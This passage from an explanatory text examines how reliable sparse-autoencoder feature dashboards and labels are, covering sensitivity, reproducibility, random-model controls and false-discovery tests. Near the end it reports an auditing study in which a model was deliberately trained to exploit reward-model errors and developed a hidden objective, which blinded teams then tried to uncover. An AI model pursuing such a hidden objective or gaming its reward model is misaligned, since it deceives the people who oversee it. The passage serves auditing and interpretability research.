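A reader can ignore weak activations caused by interference, but should change the label if the activations belong to the concept. For instance, the transport infrastructure feature fires weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular mechanical parts. These examples, along with others about tunnels, bridges and wormholes, might mean that the feature represents the broader idea of passing through something.

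Templeton and colleagues' main defence is that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, so high specificity matters most among them. They also expected very weak activations to mean little. They had found that rounding weak activations down to zero can improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error.

The invented feature shows how both sides' numbers can be right. Removing an activation of strength *f* adds roughly *f*² to the squared reconstruction error. Deleting every activation in the weakest interval would remove 65% of the feature's activations but only 9% of the sum of their squares. This would make the reconstruction only slightly worse, even though most activations in a random sample would come from that interval.

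### How much of a unit's effect comes from its strongest activations

"The most impact" can refer to the effect of one strong activation or to the combined effect of all of them. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured both for the neurons of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image in a standard test set. If *I*(*x*) is the neuron's impact on image *x*, averaged over the two measures, the share of its impact that comes from the images that activate it most is

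$$\text{top impact}(\beta)=\frac{\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{top }\beta}|I(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all }x}|I(x)|},$$

where β is the fraction of images included. The averages over all neurons were:

| Images that activate the neuron most | Share of its total impact | Impact per image, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 8.6 times |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 7.6 times |
| Top 2% | 10% | 5.1 times |
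| Top 10% | 31% | 3.1 times |
| Top 50% | 77% | 1.5 times |

A top image matters several times more than an average one, as expected from Anthropic's defence. But there are so few top images that they account for very little of what the neuron does. One earlier method for labelling neurons automatically used only the top 15 images, which account for about a quarter of one per cent of the neuron's effect. The effect was more concentrated late in the network, where the top 10% of images accounted for 39% of it, compared with 12% in the first layer.

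These figures don't transfer directly to SAE features. An SAE feature is inactive on almost every token by design, so its effects should be concentrated on fewer inputs than an ordinary neuron's. The measure also adds up absolute changes, so an image on which the neuron hurts the network's performance counts the same as one on which it helps. A neuron's weak activations could therefore account for much of its measured impact without being useful.

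Lower activations can represent a different subject from the strongest ones. Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron that responds to snow and skiing at high strengths and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A page of its top images would show only snow and skiing. Another neuron responds to birds throughout its range but to different kinds of bird at different strengths, so an accurate label would cover birds in general rather than name one species.

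Their remedy is to describe a neuron with several weighted concepts instead of a single phrase. The predicted activation on an input *x* is

$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i\,P(c_i\mid x),$$

where *P*(*c*<sub>i</sub> | *x*) is the probability that concept *c*<sub>i</sub> is present and *w*<sub>i</sub> is its weight. They choose the concepts and weights to fit the whole range of activations. For the snow neuron, the largest weights are 2.78 for "snowmobile", 2.60 for "ski" and 1.97 for "sled". The weights commit the description to predictions about moderate activations as well as strong ones, so anyone can test it on new images. A dashboard for an SAE feature could do the same, for example with a high weight for the Golden Gate Bridge and lower ones for other landmarks.

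### Could weak activations matter together?

Defenders of the critic's position also argued from circuits that weak activations can matter in combination. Later layers respond to the combined activity of up to a few hundred features on each token. A moderate push in some direction could come from one feature at strength 10 or from 20 features at strength 0.5 whose directions partly agree. The model might therefore represent something like deception through weak activations of many features whose labels are unrelated to it, and an auditor who read only strong activations would see nothing suspicious.

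Ablation is harder to interpret for the same reason. If a feature represents code errors when strongly active and contributes to unrelated calculations when weakly active, setting it to zero everywhere will disturb those calculations too. The steering results for the code error feature don't show whether it behaves this way, because clamping changes the feature on every token, whatever its original strength.

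A small change in the reconstruction can have a large effect on the output if later layers are sensitive to the direction of that change. In two of the prompts they studied, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between how strongly features fired and how much ablating them changed the answer. Strength alone is therefore a poor measure of influence. But the correlation is across different features, so it doesn't show that a given feature matters as much when it fires weakly as when it fires strongly.

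A more direct test would split each feature's activations into weak and strong at some threshold. Researchers could set the weak activations to zero across many features, measure how much worse the model predicts text, and repeat the test with the strong ones. If removing the weak activations made almost no difference, readers could safely ignore the lower intervals, but if it made predictions much worse, labels based on the top examples would be missing a significant part of what the features do.

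### Different texts, different patterns

Top examples are the strongest in a particular collection of text, and another collection can suggest a different label. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this on neurons in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated each neuron in several collections of text, and they found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each collection, but the meaning changed from one collection to the next.

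Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the texts, since common text collections each cover only a narrow range of possible English sentences. Suppose, for example, that a neuron's activation is the sum of one number for how old-fashioned a sentence sounds and another for how many names it contains. Novels vary a lot in how old-fashioned they sound, but few of their sentences are lists of names, so their top examples will mostly sound old-fashioned. In an encyclopedia, where the style hardly varies, the top examples will be lists of names. Each set of examples has an obvious pattern, but a reader couldn't tell from either set alone that the neuron responds to both properties.

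The illusion also affects directions that combine several neurons, and an SAE feature is such a direction. SAE training favours directions that are active on few inputs, and these may be more likely to have a single meaning. But the BERT study predates the use of SAEs on language models in this way, so it doesn't show how often SAE features have the same problem.

OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature suggests that some features have different kinds of top examples in different datasets. Someone who had seen only its top examples from web text, and not the jailbreaks from chat data, would probably have labeled it differently. The two sets of examples are related, though, so this is a milder case than neuron 221.

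None of the examples that Templeton and colleagues published for Claude 3 Sonnet's features come from the model's conversations with users. As a result, a feature that may be important to Sonnet's assistant character looks on its page like a feature for interviews and scripted dialogue.

A dashboard can show separate top examples from different kinds of text, such as web pages, code and conversations, and name the source of each. A single combined list would hide more, because the collection with the strongest activations could fill every place. Agreement between the separate lists would support the feature's label, but they could all miss a kind of text that nobody included.

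### Passages on which a feature fails to fire

Activating examples, however they are chosen, cannot show where a feature fails to activate even though its concept is present, as happens with the "stop" feature described earlier. Templeton and colleagues treat inactivity as the default and try to explain when a feature is active, because each feature is active only rarely.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a way to look for misses in thousands of features. Earlier tests had usually started from a feature's label and looked for text that matched it. If the feature didn't fire on that text, the label might have been too broad, or the feature might have been unreliable. Tian and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by leaving the label out:

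1. They collected 15 short passages on which the feature fires, ten with the strongest activations and five sampled in proportion to strength.
2. They showed these to GPT-4.1-mini and asked for new passages that shared whatever the originals had in common and varied in the same ways.
3. They ran ten of the new passages through the language model and the SAE.
4. They recorded the share of the ten on which the feature fired.

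For a feature that fires on mentions of watermelons, for example, the new passages would also mention watermelons. In early trials, adding an automatic label to the instructions made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. The researchers thought this was because some labels were too general, which suggests that many labels describe a broader range of text than their features respond to.

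One study tested features from an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most were highly sensitive, meaning they fired reliably on new passages meant to activate them. A high interpretability score, which measures how well a written label predicts a feature's activations, didn't guarantee this. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages and 23 on no more than a fifth. Eight didn't fire on any, though for three of those the reason may be that the passages began immediately with the words meant to activate the feature.

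Each score comes from only ten passages, so chance could account for some of the 82 features that scored 0.5 or lower. A feature that fires on 80% of similar text would score that low about 3% of the time. It would almost never score 0.2 or lower, so chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23 features that did.

Another possibility is that GPT-4.1-mini had misunderstood the pattern. To check this, the researchers showed human annotators several activating passages and one more passage, without saying where it came from. Of 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their features, annotators rated 79% "indistinguishable" from the real examples and one "unrelated". They gave the same top rating to 83% of real activating passages. So a person would usually have expected these generated passages to activate the features.

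The features might still follow a rule that neither the annotators nor GPT-4.1-mini could see in the examples. A feature for "resource" in one style of programming could be perfectly reliable within that style and still get a low score here. Either way, someone using the dashboard could not predict from the examples when the feature fires.

Tian and colleagues also found that sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The decline remained after they adjusted for how often the features fire, and it appeared in all seven SAE designs they tested, including the Matryoshka design, which was meant to reduce the problems of large dictionaries.

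These averages exclude features that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples in two million tokens, and features that often stopped firing when the researchers shortened the passages. The filters removed about half the features from the smaller dictionaries and nearly four fifths from the largest. They probably favour simple features that don't depend on distant context, so the excluded features may do worse than the averages suggest.

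The study's own dashboards offer a good remedy. Beside the usual activating examples, they show some of the generated passages and mark the tokens where the feature was expected to fire but didn't, so readers can judge whether the misses are real.

### When a specific feature silences a general one

Absorption, as in the earlier "Lily" example, is a known cause of misses. Chanin and colleagues studied it in 2024, and Tian and colleagues summarise their account using the example of a "maths" feature that stops firing on algebra.

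SAE training encourages this because it makes the features sparser at no cost to the reconstruction. Suppose maths is present on 10% of tokens and algebra on 2%, always as part of maths. If the maths feature fires on all maths, an average of 0.12 of these two features is active per token. The SAE can instead include the maths direction in the algebra feature:

$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{algebra}}'=\mathbf{d}_{\text{maths}}+\mathbf{d}_{\text{algebra}}.$$

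The algebra feature can now reconstruct an algebra token on its own, and the average falls to 0.10. In a hierarchy, this reduction requires no extra feature because algebra never appears without maths. When two concepts occur independently, a similar reduction requires a third feature for their combination.

All the examples on the maths feature's page would still be about maths, so the label would seem correct. The only clue would be the absence of algebra. Algebra makes up a fifth of all maths tokens in this case, so a random sample of 20 maths tokens would contain no algebra only about 1% of the time. A reader who thought to look for algebra could notice the gap, but would find no reason on the page to look. The display that Bricken and colleagues used for Arabic would be more helpful because it lists every feature active on a token, including the one that fires in place of the maths feature.

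### Features that lose their place after a paraphrase

A TopK SAE, like the one OpenAI used for GPT-4o, can also miss a feature because it keeps only the *k* features with the highest scores. A feature can drop out when others score higher, even if its own score has hardly changed.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests the sensitivity of features, meaning whether those that fire on a text also fire on a paraphrase of it. In GPT-2, increasing the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 features and *k* from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rarer features from 0.650 to 0.585. The average for common features fell less, from 0.998 to 0.956.

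To find out which change was responsible, they trained SAEs with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of *k*. The averages for the rarer features were:

| What varied | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*: 32, 64 or 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary size: 3,072, 6,144 or 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

On average, dictionary size made little difference to sensitivity, while raising *k* reduced it by 15 percentage points. Raising *k* also improved reconstruction, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction error would have preferred the less sensitive SAEs. Most of the decline probably occurred in the smaller dictionaries. In the main experiment, the largest dictionary scored 0.585 with the largest *k*, slightly above the 0.570 average for dictionaries of that size across all three values of *k*.

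A larger *k* puts the cutoff where many features have almost equal scores. The gap between the last feature kept and the first one rejected was below 0.01 in 10% of cases when *k* was 32 and in 54% when it was 128. Small changes in wording can reorder features that are this close. In one case, a feature in 128th place was 0.022 above the cutoff. After a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's content, it dropped to 155th and became inactive. Features closest to the cutoff disappeared after 94% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it.

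Huang and colleagues added a training penalty that applies when a paraphrase pushes an active feature below its competitors. On texts they had not used to design the method, the penalty raised the sensitivity of the rarer features in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss in reconstruction. It helped slightly in a Qwen model and not at all in a Gemma model, where fewer features were close to the cutoff.

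These results seem to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell as dictionary size grew and was higher in SAEs that allowed more features to be active. But the studies measured different things. The largest SAEs in the 2025 study give each feature its own threshold, so features don't compete to be among a fixed number of active features. The 2026 study also averaged a text's activations into a single vector before running the SAE, whereas a dashboard shows activations on individual tokens.

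The two studies also cover different features. Huang and colleagues call a feature "rare" if it fires on between 0.5% and 5% of the activations sampled, and they leave anything rarer out of their averages. This would exclude the PLOS feature, which fires on 0.02% of tokens. Failing on a paraphrase also isn't always a fault. For example, a feature for the word "alone" should stop firing when the paraphrase says "by myself".

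A dashboard page for a TopK feature could show how far each example's activation is above the cutoff. Activation strength alone doesn't show this, because the cutoff depends on the other features active on the same input.

### Patterns that readers supply

Even if the examples are representative, someone has to interpret them. People are good at finding something in common among a few sentences, and dashboard readers are looking for a pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues included random sets of sentences among those they gave to annotators. Both annotators found a pattern in 14% of the random sets. They also differed widely in how readily they reported patterns.

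If the same rate applied to dashboards, a person who read 100 pages with meaningless examples would find a pattern on about 14 of them. Researchers make this worse by going through many features and publishing the ones that seem interesting. Token colouring offers some protection, because a pattern has to fit the coloured words and not their neighbours. The BERT study doesn't measure how much this helps.

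Oikarinen and Weng cite experiments on image networks by Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), who found that people can often understand a neuron's very strongest activations but soon struggle to interpret more of its range. This creates a dilemma for designers, because the easiest examples to interpret are the least typical, and adding typical ones may leave readers with no clear idea of what the feature represents.

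One possible solution is to ask people to judge a label instead of inventing one. In *Beyond Top Activations*, a 2026 paper for the computer vision conference CVPR, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues developed a cheaper way to do this for image networks. They argue that existing studies with paid online raters are noisy and expensive, and that their results are unreliable because raters typically see only the inputs with the highest activations.

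Their method uses *importance sampling*, which shows raters the most informative inputs and then corrects for having chosen them. In general, if an input *x* makes up a share *p*(*x*) of the data but appears in the test with probability *q*(*x*), each rating *h*(*x*) gets the weight *p*/*q*:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,h(x)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)}\,h(x_j).$$

The page for the invented feature at the start of this section shows the same number of examples from each interval, and the label fits 83% of them. Weighting each example by its interval's real share of the activations corrects this figure to 35%, without changing which examples the raters see.

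Oikarinen and colleagues use a model to choose the inputs, and report that this achieves the same accuracy with about 13 times fewer inputs. They also combine the ratings statistically to allow for individual errors, which cuts the ratings needed per input by a factor of about three. Together, these changes cut the cost of an evaluation about 40-fold. The savings let them compare several automatic labelling methods on a large scale. The approach should also suit SAE features, although text may be harder to rate than pictures because a feature can depend on words far from the coloured token.

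Rating a label doesn't help with choosing one, and a rater may accept a plausible label when a better one exists. Dashboards could reduce this risk by helping readers rule out wrong labels. Alongside passages that activate the feature, a page could show near misses that contain the same words or subject but don't activate it. It could also hide some activating passages until the reader has written a label, then mix them with inactive ones for the reader to sort. Sorting them better than chance would suggest that the reader had found a real pattern.

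## Tests with blinded raters, controls and planted answers

A reader who writes a label from a dashboard and then checks it against the same dashboard is unlikely to find it wrong, so researchers have tried tests that are easier to fail. They have hidden from raters what kind of unit a dashboard describes, made dashboards for untrained models, retrained the SAE from a different initialization, and asked people to find something deliberately planted in a model.

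### Blind ratings of features and neurons

Bricken and colleagues ran a blind comparison as part of their 2023 study. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated pages without knowing whether each described an SAE feature or an ordinary neuron. For each page he formed a hypothesis from the promoted tokens and from examples across all the activation intervals, then gave it points:

| What he rated | Points |
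|---|---|
| Confidence in the hypothesis | 0–3 |
| How well the activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the promoted tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, whether a gap in strength separates them from those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the hypothesis is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14 rather than 15, because a page with perfect promoted tokens can't earn the single point for a gap.

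Jermyn scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neuron intervals, where 0 meant he could not form any hypothesis. The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable.

Slight favouritism could hardly produce a gap that large. Jermyn also found no pattern in the typical neuron, so he wasn't seeing patterns everywhere. But he was the only rater, and he had written the rubric with a colleague, Nick Turner. The blinding may also have been imperfect. SAE features usually fire on far fewer tokens than neurons do, so someone familiar with both could sometimes have guessed which he was looking at.

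The sampling also favoured the features. The team left out the 460 features that never or almost never fired, and sampled equally from every activation interval. This gave extra weight to strong activations, which are rare and fitted the hypotheses better than weak ones. A median taken over activations instead of intervals would probably be lower than 12.

Jermyn judged each hypothesis on the same examples that had suggested it. In an automated test that avoided this problem, a Claude model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used only that explanation to predict the feature's activations on 540 tokens it had not seen. Its predictions were much better for features than for neurons.

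In another test, the model received the same explanation and a list of tokens, half of them strongly promoted by the feature and half random, and had to say which were promoted. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. The explanations came only from text that activated the feature, so the result suggests that a reader of a one-layer model's dashboards could often, but not always, use what a feature detects to predict which tokens it promotes.

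### Pages for models that have learned nothing

Features may be easier to interpret than neurons without reflecting anything the model learned, because activations also contain information about the input text. For example, a feature that fires only on the word "span" could score 11 out of 14 on the 2023 rubric, with full marks for confidence, activating tokens and specificity, even if the tokens it promoted were random.

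Bricken and colleagues tested how much the text alone contributes to SAE features by shuffling the numbers within each of their model's weight matrices and training an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the resulting features fired on single tokens, including "span", "file" and "nature". Others fired on parts of recognisable material such as code, but the team could not work out why those parts and not others. They concluded that training gives a model's activations more structure than the text alone would.

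A larger study seemed to contradict this. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several random versions:

- one with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- one that also kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output
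- the model as it stood before training began

They also built a control that should fail, in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared. The model therefore could not identify repeated words.

A language model labeled 100 features from each SAE. The researchers then gave it passages with some tokens marked, and it used each label to judge whether those tokens were the ones that activated the feature. Its score was how often it ranked a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so chance is 0.5. The scores for the trained and random versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model overlapped, while the control scored close to chance.

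The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Heap and colleagues found that random versions of the smaller Pythia models scored relatively badly, and that the gap narrowed as the models grew. The clear difference that Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer model fits that trend. The studies also measured different things. Bricken and colleagues tried to make sense of the features that responded to more than one token, whereas Heap and colleagues measured whether a label predicts a feature's activations, which even a trivial label like "fires on 'span'" does almost perfectly.

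To measure how trivial the features were, Heap and colleagues took a feature's strongest examples and calculated the share *p*<sub>t</sub> of its total activation that fell on each different token *t*. The *entropy* of these shares is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t.$$

The entropy of a feature's activation across tokens is 0 if the feature fires on one token, and 3 if its activation is spread evenly over eight. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract ideas. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

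However, entropy can't replace label scores, because it was also high in the control, whose features were meaningless and so fired on all sorts of tokens. A feature with both high entropy and an accurate label is better evidence of learning than a feature with only one of the two.

A random network can produce readable features because it doesn't destroy the patterns in its input. Suppose the input is a sum of a few active features, **x** = *D***z**, where the columns of *D* are directions and most entries of **z** are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

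$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\mathbf{z}.$$

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, and an SAE can find them again. In toy experiments, random networks sometimes seemed to make the patterns even sparser. Heap and colleagues do not establish which effect matters more in language models.

This explanation also fits the finding by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Individual words and topics are already sparse in text, but a useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be sparse in a record of the moves, and the model has to compute it.

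High average label scores are therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found what a model learned. Several of the discoveries described earlier don't depend on such scores. There is no reason to expect a network with random weights to use similar directions for the Golden Gate Bridge in Korean and in Greek, or to lower its output scores for digits after a digit in base64. The text that activates an "Arabic script" feature is weaker evidence on its own, because Arabic tokens are easy to recognise from the input, so the pinned sampling and ablation results for that feature matter more than its examples.

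Heap and colleagues tested one family of models with one standard tool for writing labels. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They recommend random models as a routine comparison. Dashboards could include this comparison by showing the most similar feature from a random version of the same model.

### Do the same features return?

Training another SAE on the same model tests whether a feature belongs to the model, and training one on a different model tests whether the feature comes from the way models learn from text. Bricken and colleagues ran the second test on two one-layer models trained on the same data from different random starting points, with an SAE for each. They matched every feature in one dictionary to the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most strongly. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46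 when they matched neurons in the same way.

The features examined in detail reappeared more reliably than a typical feature in the dictionary, with correlations of 0.92 for DNA and Hebrew, 0.91 for Arabic and 0.85 for base64 letters. These features were chosen because they were easy to analyse, so a discovery about one of them is probably more reproducible than a discovery about a typical feature.

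Features that activate on similar tokens may not have similar effects. The logit weights of the two Arabic features had a correlation of only 0.23. Both features promote Arabic tokens, but small and apparently random weights on the rest of the vocabulary lower the correlation. To measure effects that matter in real text, the team multiplied a feature's activation on each token by its logit weight for the token that came next. Features with similar activations usually matched on this measure too.

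A feature can also recur across training runs without being interpretable. Neel Nanda replicated the study and found that the rare features with nearly identical detectors pointed the same way across different random seeds (the numbers that set a training run's random starting point). He took this as a sign that the direction was something real in the model, although he could not interpret it. Bricken and colleagues thought that their own cluster of very rare features was an artefact of SAE training. Recurrence can't settle whether such features are real, because a training method can produce the same artefact on every run.

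Later studies kept the language model fixed and changed only the SAE's random seed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two such SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. This figure can't be compared directly with the correlation of 0.72, because the studies used different models, SAEs and similarity measures. But it does mean that repeating a search on the same model, using an SAE trained with a different seed, might not turn up a feature that someone had already published.

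Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), whom Delisle and Tan also cite, give a less pessimistic account. They found that different SAEs often recover the same *subspaces*, the sets of directions that a group of features can produce together, even when the individual features differ, just as different pairs of directions can define the same plane. A reader could then trust that the model represents something in that subspace without trusting exactly how an SAE divides it into features. The features that recurred across SAEs also carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text.

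### When the most important features are the least reproducible

Delisle and Tan found that in seven of ten models, the features that affected the model most were less likely than others to recur in another SAE. They ranked features by how much ablating each one worsened the model's predictions, and counted a feature as recurring if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some feature in the other SAE. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features failed to recur, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

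The cause is a peculiarity of many language models called *massive activations*. A few of the model's activations are enormous, mostly on particular tokens, and help to direct attention to those tokens. As a result, most of the variation in the activations can lie along a single direction, **v**. An SAE can reproduce this signal with one feature that points along **v**, but it can also use two features that point either side of it. If **u** is any perpendicular direction, then

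$$s\,\mathbf{v}=\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\left(\frac{\mathbf{v}+\mathbf{u}}{\sqrt2}\right)+\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\left(\frac{\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{u}}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

The **u** parts cancel, so any **u** will work and each training run can produce a different pair. Real SAEs split the signal among dozens of features. Removing one of them leaves a large component along **u** uncancelled, which disturbs the model and makes the feature look very important, although it has no meaning by itself. In several models, removing only the part of a top feature that lies outside **v** did nearly as much damage as removing the whole feature.

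A TopK SAE has no reason to prefer the simpler solution, because it limits how many features fire but not how strongly. The penalty in the 2023 SAEs does prefer it, since one feature costs *s* and the pair costs √2*s*, or about 1.41*s*. Delisle and Tan's results follow this prediction:

| Model | Variance along the main direction | Top 50 that recur, TopK | Top 50 that recur, ReLU with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
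| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 6% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 56% | 97% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.4% | 10% | 98.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 90% | 95% |

The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet used a penalty like the one in the last column, so this fault is less likely in the Sonnet results. The Sonnet ranking for the Kobe Bryant question was also based on the choice between two particular answers, not on how well the model predicted text in general. The warning applies most directly to anyone who sorts a TopK dictionary by importance and reads the top dashboards first.

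Massive activations can also make a poor SAE score well on explained variance. If the main direction accounts for a share *w* of the variance, and the SAE reproduces that direction almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − *w*) times the reported unexplained share. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction, where most features a reader cares about would be.

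Their main remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred. For an existing dictionary, they left out of the ranking any features that partly align with the direction. This worked about as well and excluded at most 4% of the active features.

Retraining also improved the labels for Pythia 1.4B. One language model wrote labels for the 100 most important features and another tested them. The average score rose from 0.551, barely above chance, to 0.732 after retraining, but scores fell for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

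Delisle and Tan also tested the rankings by steering. They chose five features from each top 50 and used them to try to change whether a model wrote "is" or "are", without letting an irrelevant noun affect the choice. Steering with features from the original rankings never worked in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B or Qwen. Leaving out the misleading features raised the success rates to only 9%, 32% and 4%, respectively.

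The ablation method also affects the ranking. In GPT-2, replacing a feature's activation with another value from its normal range, only where it was already firing, produced a top 50 in which 83% of features recurred without any retraining. In Pythia 1.4B, only 27.5% did. None of the remedies made whole dictionaries much more stable. After retraining, 44% to 68% of all features recurred, so a randomly chosen feature still has a substantial chance of being absent from the next SAE.

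### Do Sonnet's safety features recur?

A critic of the Sonnet study tried a rough version of this test in 2024, using the published lists of safety-related features. The critic found related features in the largest dictionary's list for 7 of the 22 features listed for the smallest. The critic concluded that SAEs don't find a consistent set of features, and worried that the random seed might determine whether even a feature crucial to AI safety appears.

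Another reader replied that the lists were not exhaustive, so a missing entry might mean only that nobody had looked for the feature or chosen to print it. The critic agreed that this was plausible but pointed out that some entries in the two lists matched neatly, which seemed unlikely if the researchers had picked features haphazardly.

The reply is a serious objection, because the largest dictionary has about 12 million active features and the study printed only a few dozen of them. The count reflects the overlap between two editors' selections at least as much as it reflects the SAEs. Feature splitting is another difficulty, because the narrower features in the large dictionary may have labels that no longer resemble the original.

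Both dictionaries describe the same layer of the same model, so a proper test would be simple for someone with access. For each of the 22 features, a researcher could search the entire larger dictionary for the most similar direction and the most similar activations.

### Counting false discoveries

Someone who searches a large dictionary for features related to a subject will find some that appear related only by chance. If a researcher tested 32,768 features that had nothing to do with whether a film review is positive, each at the usual 5% significance level, about 1,640 would still appear related. The researcher could not rule out all of these by reading their dashboards, since some would show examples that suggested a plausible connection.

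Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, borrowed a solution from statistics. For every feature, the method generates a *knockoff*, an artificial variable with the same pattern of correlations with the other features. It generates the knockoffs without using the answers, so they can't tell positive reviews from negative ones except through the real features. A classifier then receives both the features and their knockoffs. For feature *j*, the statistic is

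$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|,$$

where β<sub>j</sub> is the weight the classifier gives the feature and β̃<sub>j</sub> is the weight it gives the knockoff. If the feature is irrelevant, either weight is equally likely to be larger. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to luck. The method keeps features with *W*<sub>j</sub> ≥ *t*, using the lowest threshold *t* that satisfies

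$$\frac{1+\#\{W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{W_j\ge t\}}\le 0.1.$$

Enkhbayar applied this method to 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using the 512 features with the highest average activation in an SAE for Pythia 70M. Of these features, 129 passed. The method was set so that, on average, at most 10% of the features that pass are false discoveries, or about 13 of 129.

The study describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. A feature for commas or actors' names might be genuine but unrelated to whether a reviewer liked the film. A feature could also fail because another feature carries the same information, as often happens after feature splitting. Passing the test shows that a feature helps to predict the labels people gave the reviews, but not that Pythia uses the feature.

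The 10% figure also depends on an approximation. The knockoffs come from a bell-shaped distribution, while an SAE feature is usually zero and occasionally large. Using 512 very active features reduces this mismatch (the top-ranked one fires on 74% of inputs) but excludes the kind of rare, specific features that make the most interesting dashboards. The experiment also used only one dataset and one random seed.

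Knockoffs would still suit some of the searches described earlier, such as the one in which Templeton and colleagues found their unsafe code feature. Before reading any dashboards, researchers could use knockoffs to estimate how many of the features the classifier relied on were selected by chance. Steering would still be necessary because it tests something different.

### Planted answers

None of these tests has a list of correct answers, because nobody knows which features Claude 3 Sonnet really has, or whether the idea of "real" features applies to it. Researchers can get around this by planting a known answer.

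The simplest version uses artificial data. Following earlier work by Sharkey and colleagues, Heap and colleagues invented a set of directions, combined a few of them at a time to make each data point, and trained SAEs on the results. They then measured how well the SAE's directions **d**<sub>j</sub> matched the *n* planted directions **g**<sub>i</sub>, using

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\cos(\mathbf{g}_i,\mathbf{d}_j).$$

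The match was nearly perfect with enough features and a suitable sparsity penalty. This confirms that the method works when the data are sparse sums of directions. The test doesn't establish whether a language model's activations have that form, and it didn't involve anyone reading dashboards.

In March 2025, Anthropic ran a test that included the readers. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective. Developers often train chatbots using a *reward model*, a separate system that scores answers. The researchers taught their model about a set of supposed errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that were not part of this training, which suggested it had acquired a general aim of doing whatever reward models prefer.

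Four teams then investigated the model for worrying behaviour and its causes, without knowing the objective or how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams found the objective, using techniques that included SAEs, prompts designed to draw it out, and searches of the training data. The team that failed could only send the model prompts, while the other three also had its training data and its weights, which an SAE requires.

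This is much stronger evidence about people using features than a collection of striking dashboards, because the teams could have been wrong and someone else knew the answer. It is weak evidence about what the features contributed, because there were only four teams and the successful ones had several advantages over the unsuccessful one. Even if access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access.

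The training data was a particularly large advantage because it described the reward-model errors in words, which was how the model had learned about them. A team could therefore find the explanation by searching the text. An undesirable objective that arose by accident might not be described in the training data. A clearer test of dashboards would give every team the weights and the data, give SAEs to only half the teams, and repeat the game with many different hidden objectives.

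### Acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones

Even if a discovery made with an SAE is genuine, a simpler method might have been enough. A small comparison by Templeton and colleagues favoured SAE features over linear probes, but larger comparisons in 2025 favoured the probes.

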